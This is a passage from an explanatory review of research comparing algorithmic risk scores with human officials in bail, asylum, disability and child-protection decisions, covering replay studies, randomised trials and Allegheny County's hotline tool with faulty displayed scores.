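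Accuracy was measured by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one recording the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

The Challenge gives agencies strong reason to doubt that a bigger database will let them predict which families will get into trouble. It isn't evidence for leaving predictions to caseworkers, because no caseworkers took part. An official could help if the missing information is something a home visit would reveal, but not if it doesn't exist yet, as when a parent loses a job the following year.

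### How much officials differ

A fixed formula gives identical files identical scores, whereas an official's decision can depend heavily on which official handles the file. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared grant rates among American asylum judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If the two judges' caseloads were roughly alike, at least one judge's grant rate must have been more than 40 percentage points away from the right rate, whatever that was.

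Differences between examiners are less extreme for disability claims, but they affect far more people. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) matched applications for American disability insurance to the examiners who handled them. It estimated that 23% of applicants were on the margin, meaning that one examiner might grant them benefits and another might not.

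Bail judges differ too, even when they see the same risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. After adjusting for when each judge sat, they found that the strictest released just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient over 95%.

Differences between officials' average approval rates can understate how often they disagree. Two examiners who each approve 40 of the same 100 claims have identical rates, but if they have only 30 approvals in common, they disagree on 20 claims. Some differences in rates, however, reflect how strict officials are rather than noise.

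Replacing all these officials with one formula would stop outcomes from depending on who decides the case, but the formula could still be wrong. If it gave the wrong answer for a certain kind of asylum claim, it would do so for every such claim, and applicants would lose the chance of being assigned a judge who saw the mistake.

### Replaying past decisions

Researchers can estimate what would happen if a formula replaced an official by applying it to past cases. For example, they can take a year of bail cases, use the formula to select which defendants to release, and compare the results with what happened under the judges. The difficulty is selective labels. If a judge jailed a defendant whom the formula would have released, nobody knows whether that defendant would have come back to court.

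Ignoring the jailed defendants can make the formula look better than it is. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants with a low score, and 6 of the 60 fail to appear. The formula would have released all 100. If the other 40 would have failed to appear at the same rate, the total would be 10. But if the judges jailed those 40 because they noticed something worrying that isn't in the data, and half of the 40 would have failed to appear, the total would be 26. Burgess had the same problem, since he could count parole violations only among men who had been released.

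Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around the problem in bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their method relied on defendants coming before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of all 90 are known. The formula then picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 to jail as well, which leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judges. If fewer of the formula's 80 fail to appear in court than of the strict judges' 80, the formula has chosen better than the strict judges whom to jail.

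This method, called contraction, does not require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. However, it can only test the effect of jailing more defendants than the lenient judges did. It provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, some of whom the formula might have released.

For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues used the formula to rank all defendants, including those judges had jailed. This required assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, following the formula's rankings reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Judges had released many defendants whom the formula ranked among the riskiest, so jailing them and releasing low-risk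 defendants instead made a large difference.

Those figures did much to persuade economists that algorithms could improve bail decisions, but they describe New York before 2020, when the state abolished money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Judges there no longer make many of the decisions in the simulation. The judges in the study also worked without the researchers' algorithm, so the estimates don't show whether an agency that already has a formula should let officials overrule it.

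### Bail judges who overruled a formula

Angelova and colleagues studied a city that had been giving bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

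Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

These judges were unusually easy to evaluate. The law required them to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended). They weren't supposed to punish anyone or consider guilt. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes, so the report contained most of what they knew.

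#### Comparing at the same release rate

A strict judge will detain people whom the algorithm would release even if both agree on who is riskiest. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For judge j, they calculated

Δ = M_j − M_s(j)

where M_j is the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, and M_s(j) is the share the algorithm would have had if it had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.

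Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. If 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores (15%) would have committed misconduct, Δ is the difference, 2.5 percentage points. A judge who released the same 80 people as the algorithm would have a Δ of zero, even if the algorithm's designers had intended more or fewer releases.

M_s(j) is hard to estimate because judges jailed some of the people with low scores, and we don't know how those people would have behaved if released. Without any assumption about their behaviour, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The two limits come from assuming that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

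As in New York, the researchers could get around this problem because, within a given time and shift, defendants came before judges more or less at random. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14% among those they release. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group if nobody were jailed is 15%. Angelova and colleagues drew such a line for each of a series of score cutoffs and joined up the results. The estimates assume that the line continues in the same direction, but it usually didn't have to be extended far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

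#### The results

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. In the journal version of the study, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% figure and report that the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

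Another figure supports the surprising result of the comparison with random release. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate if judges had released everyone is 14.7%, so the defendants they jailed were, if anything, slightly less likely to commit misconduct if released than the defendants they let go.

Both shares are uncertain. The 69% has a standard error of about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The 90% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to 20%. The estimate of how much overrides worsen outcomes on average is much more precise, with a standard error of only half a point.

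There is better evidence that judges differ in skill. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that judges who did badly in the first half tended to do badly in the second, which luck alone would not explain. For judges with a predicted gap of one percentage point based on their early cases, the gap in the later cases averaged 0.69 points.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the judges did not do worse simply because they had a different aim, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial equality. About a third of them treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same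 risk more equally than the algorithm did, and the more accurate judges were more likely to be in that third.

A better formula would have outperformed the judges by only slightly more. The city's algorithm added up points. Replacing it with the kind of machine-learning model used in the New York study would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the formula from 90% to 95%.

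#### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may well have done worse, and it isn't the same as the 10% who did better. As a group, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above.

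Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. High-skill judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as whether the defendant was on probation.

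To test whether anything else improved the judges' decisions, the researchers trained one model to imitate the high-skill judges and another to imitate the low-skill judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm. Misconduct rates under the two models were nearly identical. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own usual practice consistently.

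Some of those outside facts were in the report. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. Low-skill judges were also more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

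Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated cases. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had almost no bearing on the next defendant. The graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, shows a maximum drop of about 12 points. High-skill judges barely changed. Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people whom the algorithm considered low-risk, and release rates recovered by the fourth shift. This is noise in the sense of the previous section, and it had fairly serious consequences for defendants who happened to appear that week.

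High-skill and low-skill judges also set different conditions of release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while high-skill judges were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race.

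Angelova and colleagues interpret this as skill in using information, but the conditions judges set could also explain it. If drug treatment helps people avoid misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if their predictions are no better than anyone else's. Some of the apparent skill at prediction may therefore come from helping defendants, which a formula that only recommends release or detention can't do.

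It also isn't clear how much of the better judges' knowledge an agency could add to a formula. The judges worked mainly from a written report, so in principle an agency should be able to add most of it. But when the researchers added the extra facts they could code from the reports, the resulting model explained almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. Those judges were helped by something in how they read a report that the coded facts didn't capture.

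If the aim is only to reduce misconduct, the evidence favours letting this algorithm decide alone rather than letting every judge override it. Letting only the best judges override it would be better still, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with more than three years of data. Most benefit offices would have fewer recorded outcomes for each official, and many would have none.

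### Beyond the courtroom

The pattern isn't limited to judges. Angelova and colleagues mention research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite a finding that when doctors departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat, they mostly had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They may do so because they know when a guideline doesn't fit, although people can also be wrong about their own treatment.

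Comparisons on past cases are more reliable when an agency has made some of its decisions at random. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose some workplaces for inspection at random from a list of those with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces that inspectors visited with those on the list that they didn't. An inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The paper also estimated that OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces.

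Because of the lottery, this replay does not depend on guesses about why inspectors avoided certain workplaces. It also measures injuries prevented, whereas the bail studies measure only how well someone picked out risky people. That difference matters because an employer with many injuries may be in a dangerous business that an inspector can do little to make safer. But the replay compares two ways of using records to choose workplaces, and does not test the formula against an experienced inspector who knows which local firms neglect safety.

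### Other aims and changed behaviour

Researchers who compare formulas and officials on past cases must choose which outcome to count, and the comparison works best when the law specifies that outcome. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately pursue several aims. Most welfare decisions are more like sentencing than bail in this respect. In the homeless services that Pokharel and colleagues studied, researchers who counted only how many households kept their housing would treat it as a mistake to choose the most vulnerable household over the one that would gain most.

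Even a well-defined outcome may be a poor record of what people did. Whether a defendant is arrested again depends on the police as well as the defendant. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier, and a judge who gives their past arrests less weight for that reason will seem inaccurate when predictions are checked against new arrests.

The other assumption is that everyone would have behaved the same way if the formula had been in use. OSHA's injury records came from employers. If firms learned that reporting more injuries led to inspections, some would presumably report fewer, and the formula would start to favour firms that hid injuries over firms that prevented them. A benefit claimant who learns which answers lead to a check has a similar incentive. Past records can't contain these reactions because the formula wasn't yet in use.

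Officials might also react to the formula, but in the simulations its choice always takes effect. Angelova and colleagues hold each judge's release rate fixed to isolate skill at ranking defendants, but a court that trusted the formula's ranking might choose a different rate. Releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year in their city, with an estimated gain of $58 million in earnings and government benefits. That figure assumes that the people released would have behaved as the extrapolation predicts, and that supervision officers and courts could have handled them all.

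## Randomised trials of officials with and without a prediction

Past cases can't show how officials would react to a formula they never saw. In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases come with a prediction. The two sets of cases are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so any difference between them too large to be chance must come from the prediction. Few researchers have run such trials on live government decisions. The two most informative were in child protection in Colorado and in a bail court in Wisconsin.

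### A score for child protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of child abuse or neglect. A team heard the caller's allegation, looked up the family's history and had to agree on whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one for about 30% of the children in the trial.

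For a random selection of families, the team could also see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score comes from a logistic regression fitted to about 500,000 past records and estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model's AUC is 0.76, slightly better than that of the similar tool in Allegheny County. The model's most useful inputs describe the household's earlier contact with child protection services. It does not use race, ethnicity, disability or the new allegation.

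Workers could look up nearly everything the formula used, and they also knew why someone had called, which the formula did not take into account. Their training stressed this difference. State law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score high, but the team shouldn't send anyone if the caller describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

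Software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden. In both groups, a worker checked the tool after the team had heard the allegation. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in 73% of the cases where it was meant to be available, and they may have seen it in others. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The average child in the trial was the subject of 2.2 reports, so a new draw for each report would soon have shown teams the scores of many families in the comparison group.

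The final sample contained 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers dropped 238 children because coding errors at the organisation that built the tool and ran the randomisation had overwritten some assignments. Another 80 children moved from the hidden group to the shown group during the trial. Assuming the least favourable outcomes for those 80 reduces the main estimate by about a fifth.

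### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state because an agency's own records depend on its decisions, which makes them a poor measure of whether it protects children. The hidden group had 16.6 injury admissions per 100 children, and the shown group had about 13.2, which is 21% lower. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, was 0.068. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% lower to about 2% higher.

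The main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care might have prevented. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group whose officials were shown the prediction, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, and the weakest had a p-value of 0.10.

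The largest effect was on the children who fared worst. In the shown group, 0.6% of children were in the worst 1% of the index, compared with 1.5% in the hidden group, a difference of about 20 children. This comparison was not in the original plan, so its p-value of 0.004 is weaker evidence than it would be for a planned comparison. The claim that the tool saves more than it costs also rests on this result. At a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. However, some of those children may already have been maltreated before the trial.

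Two other checks support the main result. In 11% of the cases assigned to the shown group, workers tried to see the score but couldn't, and those children fared about as well as those in the hidden group. Total hospital visits barely changed, so families don't seem to have been avoiding hospitals. The trial found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to reliably detect even a 15% change in removals.

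Teams sent investigators to about the same share of children when they saw the score as when they didn't. In both cases, the investigation rate barely varied with the score, partly because the new allegation was often enough to decide whether to investigate, and partly because the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

The teams still seem to have chosen better when they had the score. The two groups were formed at random, so they contained children at similar risk. Among children whom the teams chose not to investigate, the index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, which suggests that the children they left alone were safer, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in this group, compared with 6% in the group whose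 scores were hidden from the teams. The investigators couldn't see the scores in either group, so they had little reason to look harder for injuries in one than the other.

### What the teams discussed

The meeting notes offer some clues about how a score could improve teams' choices even though they didn't follow it. Grimon and Mills used a text model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics predicted when a team had access to a score. The AUC was about 0.55, so the discussions differed only slightly.

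The researchers also compared the wording of the notes. Terms for siblings and custody appeared in 59% of notes in the hidden group and 63% in the shown group. Terms for time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 65% and 69% respectively. One explanation is that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to how the new allegation fitted into it.

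This would help most in difficult cases, and the benefits were concentrated there. For the children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, about half of the total, the harm index was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the score than without it. For the other children it was unchanged. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit.

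However, the word counts are weak evidence because the researchers chose the groups of words with the tool's design in mind. It is also possible that any display about the family's history would have helped, whatever number it showed. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score and others only a reminder to consider the history.

### Results for different groups

When teams did not have the score, Hispanic children, girls and children in families that received food assistance had significantly worse results on the harm index than other children. Black children also had worse results, but that estimate was very imprecise. All four gaps were smaller when teams had the score.

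| Group | Children in the group | Gap without the score (standard deviations) | Estimated change in the gap | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Families with food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | −55% | 0.17 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four were jointly highly significant, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a software command. They now argue from the data that the gaps are unlikely to have widened for ethnicity, sex and income, and they are more cautious about race.

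The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. According to the regression estimates, among children with below-median scores, teams that couldn't see the score investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others. Teams that could see it investigated about 32% and 30%. This would be a large change, but some of the subgroups behind it contain only about two dozen Black children. The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores, found a smaller change that wasn't statistically significant.

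### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the score and does not allow one for others. Grimon and Mills therefore used two methods to estimate how the algorithm would have done on its own.

One method estimates what would happen if the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. It uses the hidden group, where the teams' choices and the children's later hospital visits are both known. When the team's choice matches the rule, the child's recorded outcome is kept. When the team investigated but the rule would not have, the child is assumed to have done just as well without the investigation. This assumption favours the algorithm, because skipping an investigation never counts as harming a child.

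When the rule would have investigated but the team did not, the method subtracts an assumed benefit from the child's harm score:

harm under the rule = max(y − R, H)

Here y is the child's actual harm score, R is the benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible score, which a child with no relevant hospital visits would have. If R is 0.5 and H is −0.3, for example, a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.3, while a score of −0.1 could only fall to −0.3. Nobody knows the true R, so the researchers tried a range of values.

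For benefits below one standard deviation, which the paper considers realistic, teams with the score had slightly better outcomes than the algorithm alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two did about equally well. The paper's summary goes further and says that people with the algorithm would outperform automation. Because the assumptions strongly favoured the algorithm, these results are decent evidence for the teams, but they don't show that the teams did better.

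The other method tests whether teams should have followed the score slightly more often. Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would help only if the children with that score whom teams currently do not investigate come to harm. Those children's average harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the hidden group, but only about 0.1 above it in the shown group. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but teams that could use the score as they liked had already achieved most of the possible gain. The difference between the groups at this score had a p-value of 0.07.

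Estimating whom the algorithm would have investigated is easier, because it requires no guess about the benefits. Investigating the highest-scoring 30% would have reached significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose without the tool. Both methods test a rule that ranks children by risk of removal, so a formula that estimated which children would benefit from a visit might do better.

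### A bail judge with and without a score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the use of algorithmic risk scores by bail judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of such scores in criminal justice. Earlier experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the Dane County trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone.

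The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A set of rules then turns these ratings into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. The judge received this information only in randomly selected cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and uses interim data, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. According to Grimon and Mills, it evaluates only one judge.

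#### The judge alone and the judge with the score

Selective labels are a problem here too, but randomisation solves part of it, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases more of these people without bail in one group, the judge must be demanding unnecessary bail from fewer people in that group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With it, the judge releases 630 who behave well and 160 who don't. We don't know how many in each group would have behaved well in total, but we know that 30 more of them avoided bail. The score has prevented 30 unnecessary bail demands and added 10 releases that went wrong. In general,

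change in cost = (B₁ − B₀) − ℓ(G₁ − G₀)

where B is the share of all cases in which the judge released someone who misbehaved, and G is the share in which the judge released someone who behaved well. The subscript 1 means with the score and 0 means without it. The weight ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary bail demand relative to a release that goes wrong. In the example, the cost falls by 0.02, or two percentage points, if both mistakes count equally. If an unnecessary bail demand counts only a quarter as much, it rises by 0.25 points.

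In the actual trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake or to their total. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. This may be partly because the judge's decisions hardly changed. They matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in just over 75% when the judge had.

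#### The score alone

This trial had no algorithm-only group either. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the score's performance from the cases where it differed from the judge's decision. The 943 cases that the judge decided without the score divide as follows.

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demands cash bail | 89 | 149 |

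When the judge and the score agree, they make the same mistakes, so those cases don't affect the comparison between them. In the 195 cases where only the score favoured bail, the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. The outcome is uncertain only in the 89 cases where the judge alone favoured bail.

If, for illustration, a quarter of the 195 misbehaved, the score would have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146, which is 97 more mistakes than the judge made. If all 89 people in the uncertain group would have behaved well, the score would make 89 fewer mistakes than the judge in that group, leaving it with 8 more overall. If all 89 would have misbehaved, it would have 186 more overall. The exact difference is unknown, but in this example the score does worse than the judge whatever the missing outcomes were.

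Using a more refined version of this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For missed court dates and violent crime, it would also have led to significantly more mistakes overall. They report that a large language model also did worse than the judge, but that result is weak evidence about models released since 2024.

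Angelova and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with this one. They estimated that an algorithm beat 90% of bail judges when it released the same share of defendants as each judge did. In Dane County the rates differed, because the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in about 25%. The Dane County comparison therefore tests how strict the recommendation is as well as how well it picks out risky defendants.

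The rule's strictness alone could almost produce the result for violent crime. About 5% of defendants were recorded as committing a new violent offence. If 5% would commit one when released without bail, a rule that demands bail from 36% must be wrong in at least 31% of cases, while a judge who demands it from 25% can be wrong in at most 30%. So a less strict version of the same score might have done much better. The method also counts bail as correct whenever the defendant would misbehave without it, even if bail wouldn't have prevented the misbehaviour.

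Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the lack of improvement when the judge had the score as a sign that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. That is a reasonable reading of a careful trial, but interim results from one judge can't show how others would respond, particularly those who are less consistent to begin with.

### Experiments away from live cases

Laboratory experiments are cheaper and far more numerous. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 of them in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two tended to improve results when people alone were more accurate than the system, but tended to produce worse results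 than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

The experiments in that review date from 2020 to mid-2023, so its average reflects older systems and how people used them at the time. The Colorado trial may be a later example of the favourable case. Grimon and Mills connect their result to the review's suggestion that people and algorithms work best together when people have more expertise in a task and know where they have an advantage.

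Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on predicting crime by Green and Chen, in which participants with algorithmic advice predicted better than those without it, but still did much worse than the algorithm. In another crime prediction experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases, although they could have improved their scores by deferring to it more.

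Officials might instead defer too much, or defer only when the advice confirms what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both possibilities in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). To detect automation bias, they gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other information that should have made them doubt it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

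The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. This happened whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the result may not last and may not hold in countries without such a scandal.

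A comparison with a human expert also misses one kind of over-reliance. If officials accept poor advice from colleagues and computers equally often, the experiment will show no special trust in the computer, even though the officials aren't checking enough. Survey participants also have no backlog and don't see the same tool give the right answer hundreds of times before it gives a wrong one.

### Why the results differ

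The studies use different standards of success. Grimon and Mills found that workers with the score did better than workers without it, while the main result of the 2024 review compares people working with a machine against the better of the person or the machine alone. An agency needs the first comparison to decide whether to give its staff a tool. If it is considering replacing staff with the tool, it needs to know how the tool performs alone, which neither field trial tested directly.

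Whether people have information that the algorithm lacks also matters. In the Colorado trial, workers heard an allegation that they knew the formula couldn't use. In many laboratory studies, participants see the same few facts as the algorithm, so they can add to its prediction only by weighing those facts better. Laboratory descriptions also leave out much of the irrelevant material that reaches a real court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that this makes unaided people perform better than they would at work, which may leave less for a tool to improve.

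Most laboratory participants decide alone, as the Dane County judge did, while the Colorado teams had to reach agreement. A worker who misread the score or relied on a stray impression might have had to defend that judgement to four colleagues. Grimon and Mills found that some group disparities fell more in larger teams, but they found no clear difference in overall harm. The trial did not randomise team size, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

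Under time pressure, an official may accept a score without thinking, but a score can also save time otherwise spent searching records. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each decision and a lot of history to read. Their meetings got no shorter with the tool, which fits the idea that they used the time it saved to discuss something else. A score can't save search time for a participant who has only a one-paragraph description to read.

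The most important difference between the trials may be the outcome they measured. The Dane County trial and most of the crime experiments assessed people on whether their decisions or predictions matched a defendant's later behaviour. The Colorado trial measured injuries, which its formula wasn't built to predict. If the researchers had looked only at whether teams investigated the children with the highest scores, they would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

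Chance could also explain some of the contrast, since the main result in Colorado only just reached statistical significance. Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated a similar tool in another child protection agency. Grimon and Mills report that this study found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Disruption from COVID-19 and a different method of randomisation left it with too little statistical power to detect effects on the children.

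## Deployed tools that officials may overrule

In a trial, officials use a new tool for a year or so and know that researchers are watching. Tools in daily use leave a longer record, which includes breakdowns that researchers could not ethically cause on purpose. But nobody withholds the score from officials in a random half of the cases, so each study needs some other comparison. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline has given researchers an unusual number of such comparisons.

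### How the hotline uses its score

The county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. A call worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family's history, recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision.

The first version, in use until November 2018, had two models. One estimated how likely the county was to remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

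State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For other allegations, workers could disagree with the score unless the removal model gave a child 18 or more. In that case, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and it went ahead unless a supervisor stopped it and documented the reasons.

### Wrong scores on the screen

For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because live database queries sometimes returned zero for values that weren't zero. A family with a long history could look as if it had little or none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown, using 11,802 reports in which workers had seen a score and were free to decide. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

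At a given displayed score, the share of reports that workers investigated varied with the correct score, so they were not simply following the screen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Of the families they then visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was.

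Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated such reports less often only in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, though they would have investigated some of the mislabelled reports anyway. A later version of the study by the same researchers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in reports that needed a supervisor's approval to close.

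The workers may not have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had listed the facts behind each score, which implies that they hadn't. Workers could still see the family's correct history in the county's records, and they had heard the call. A worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score is calculated from those records.

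But workers still took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but a larger share of those had high scores afterwards. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The most likely explanation is that workers considered both the score and their own reading of the file, and that their reading limited the damage when the score was wrong. In a fully automated system, every false zero would have fed directly into a decision.

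This protection may depend on the workers' experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read raw records. Someone who has always had a score on the screen may not develop that skill. The correct score is also only what the tool should have displayed, which isn't the same as the child's actual risk. Investigators' decisions to open cases are better evidence because investigators didn't see the score, but these decisions exist only for families whom workers chose to investigate.

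### Racial gaps with and without the workers

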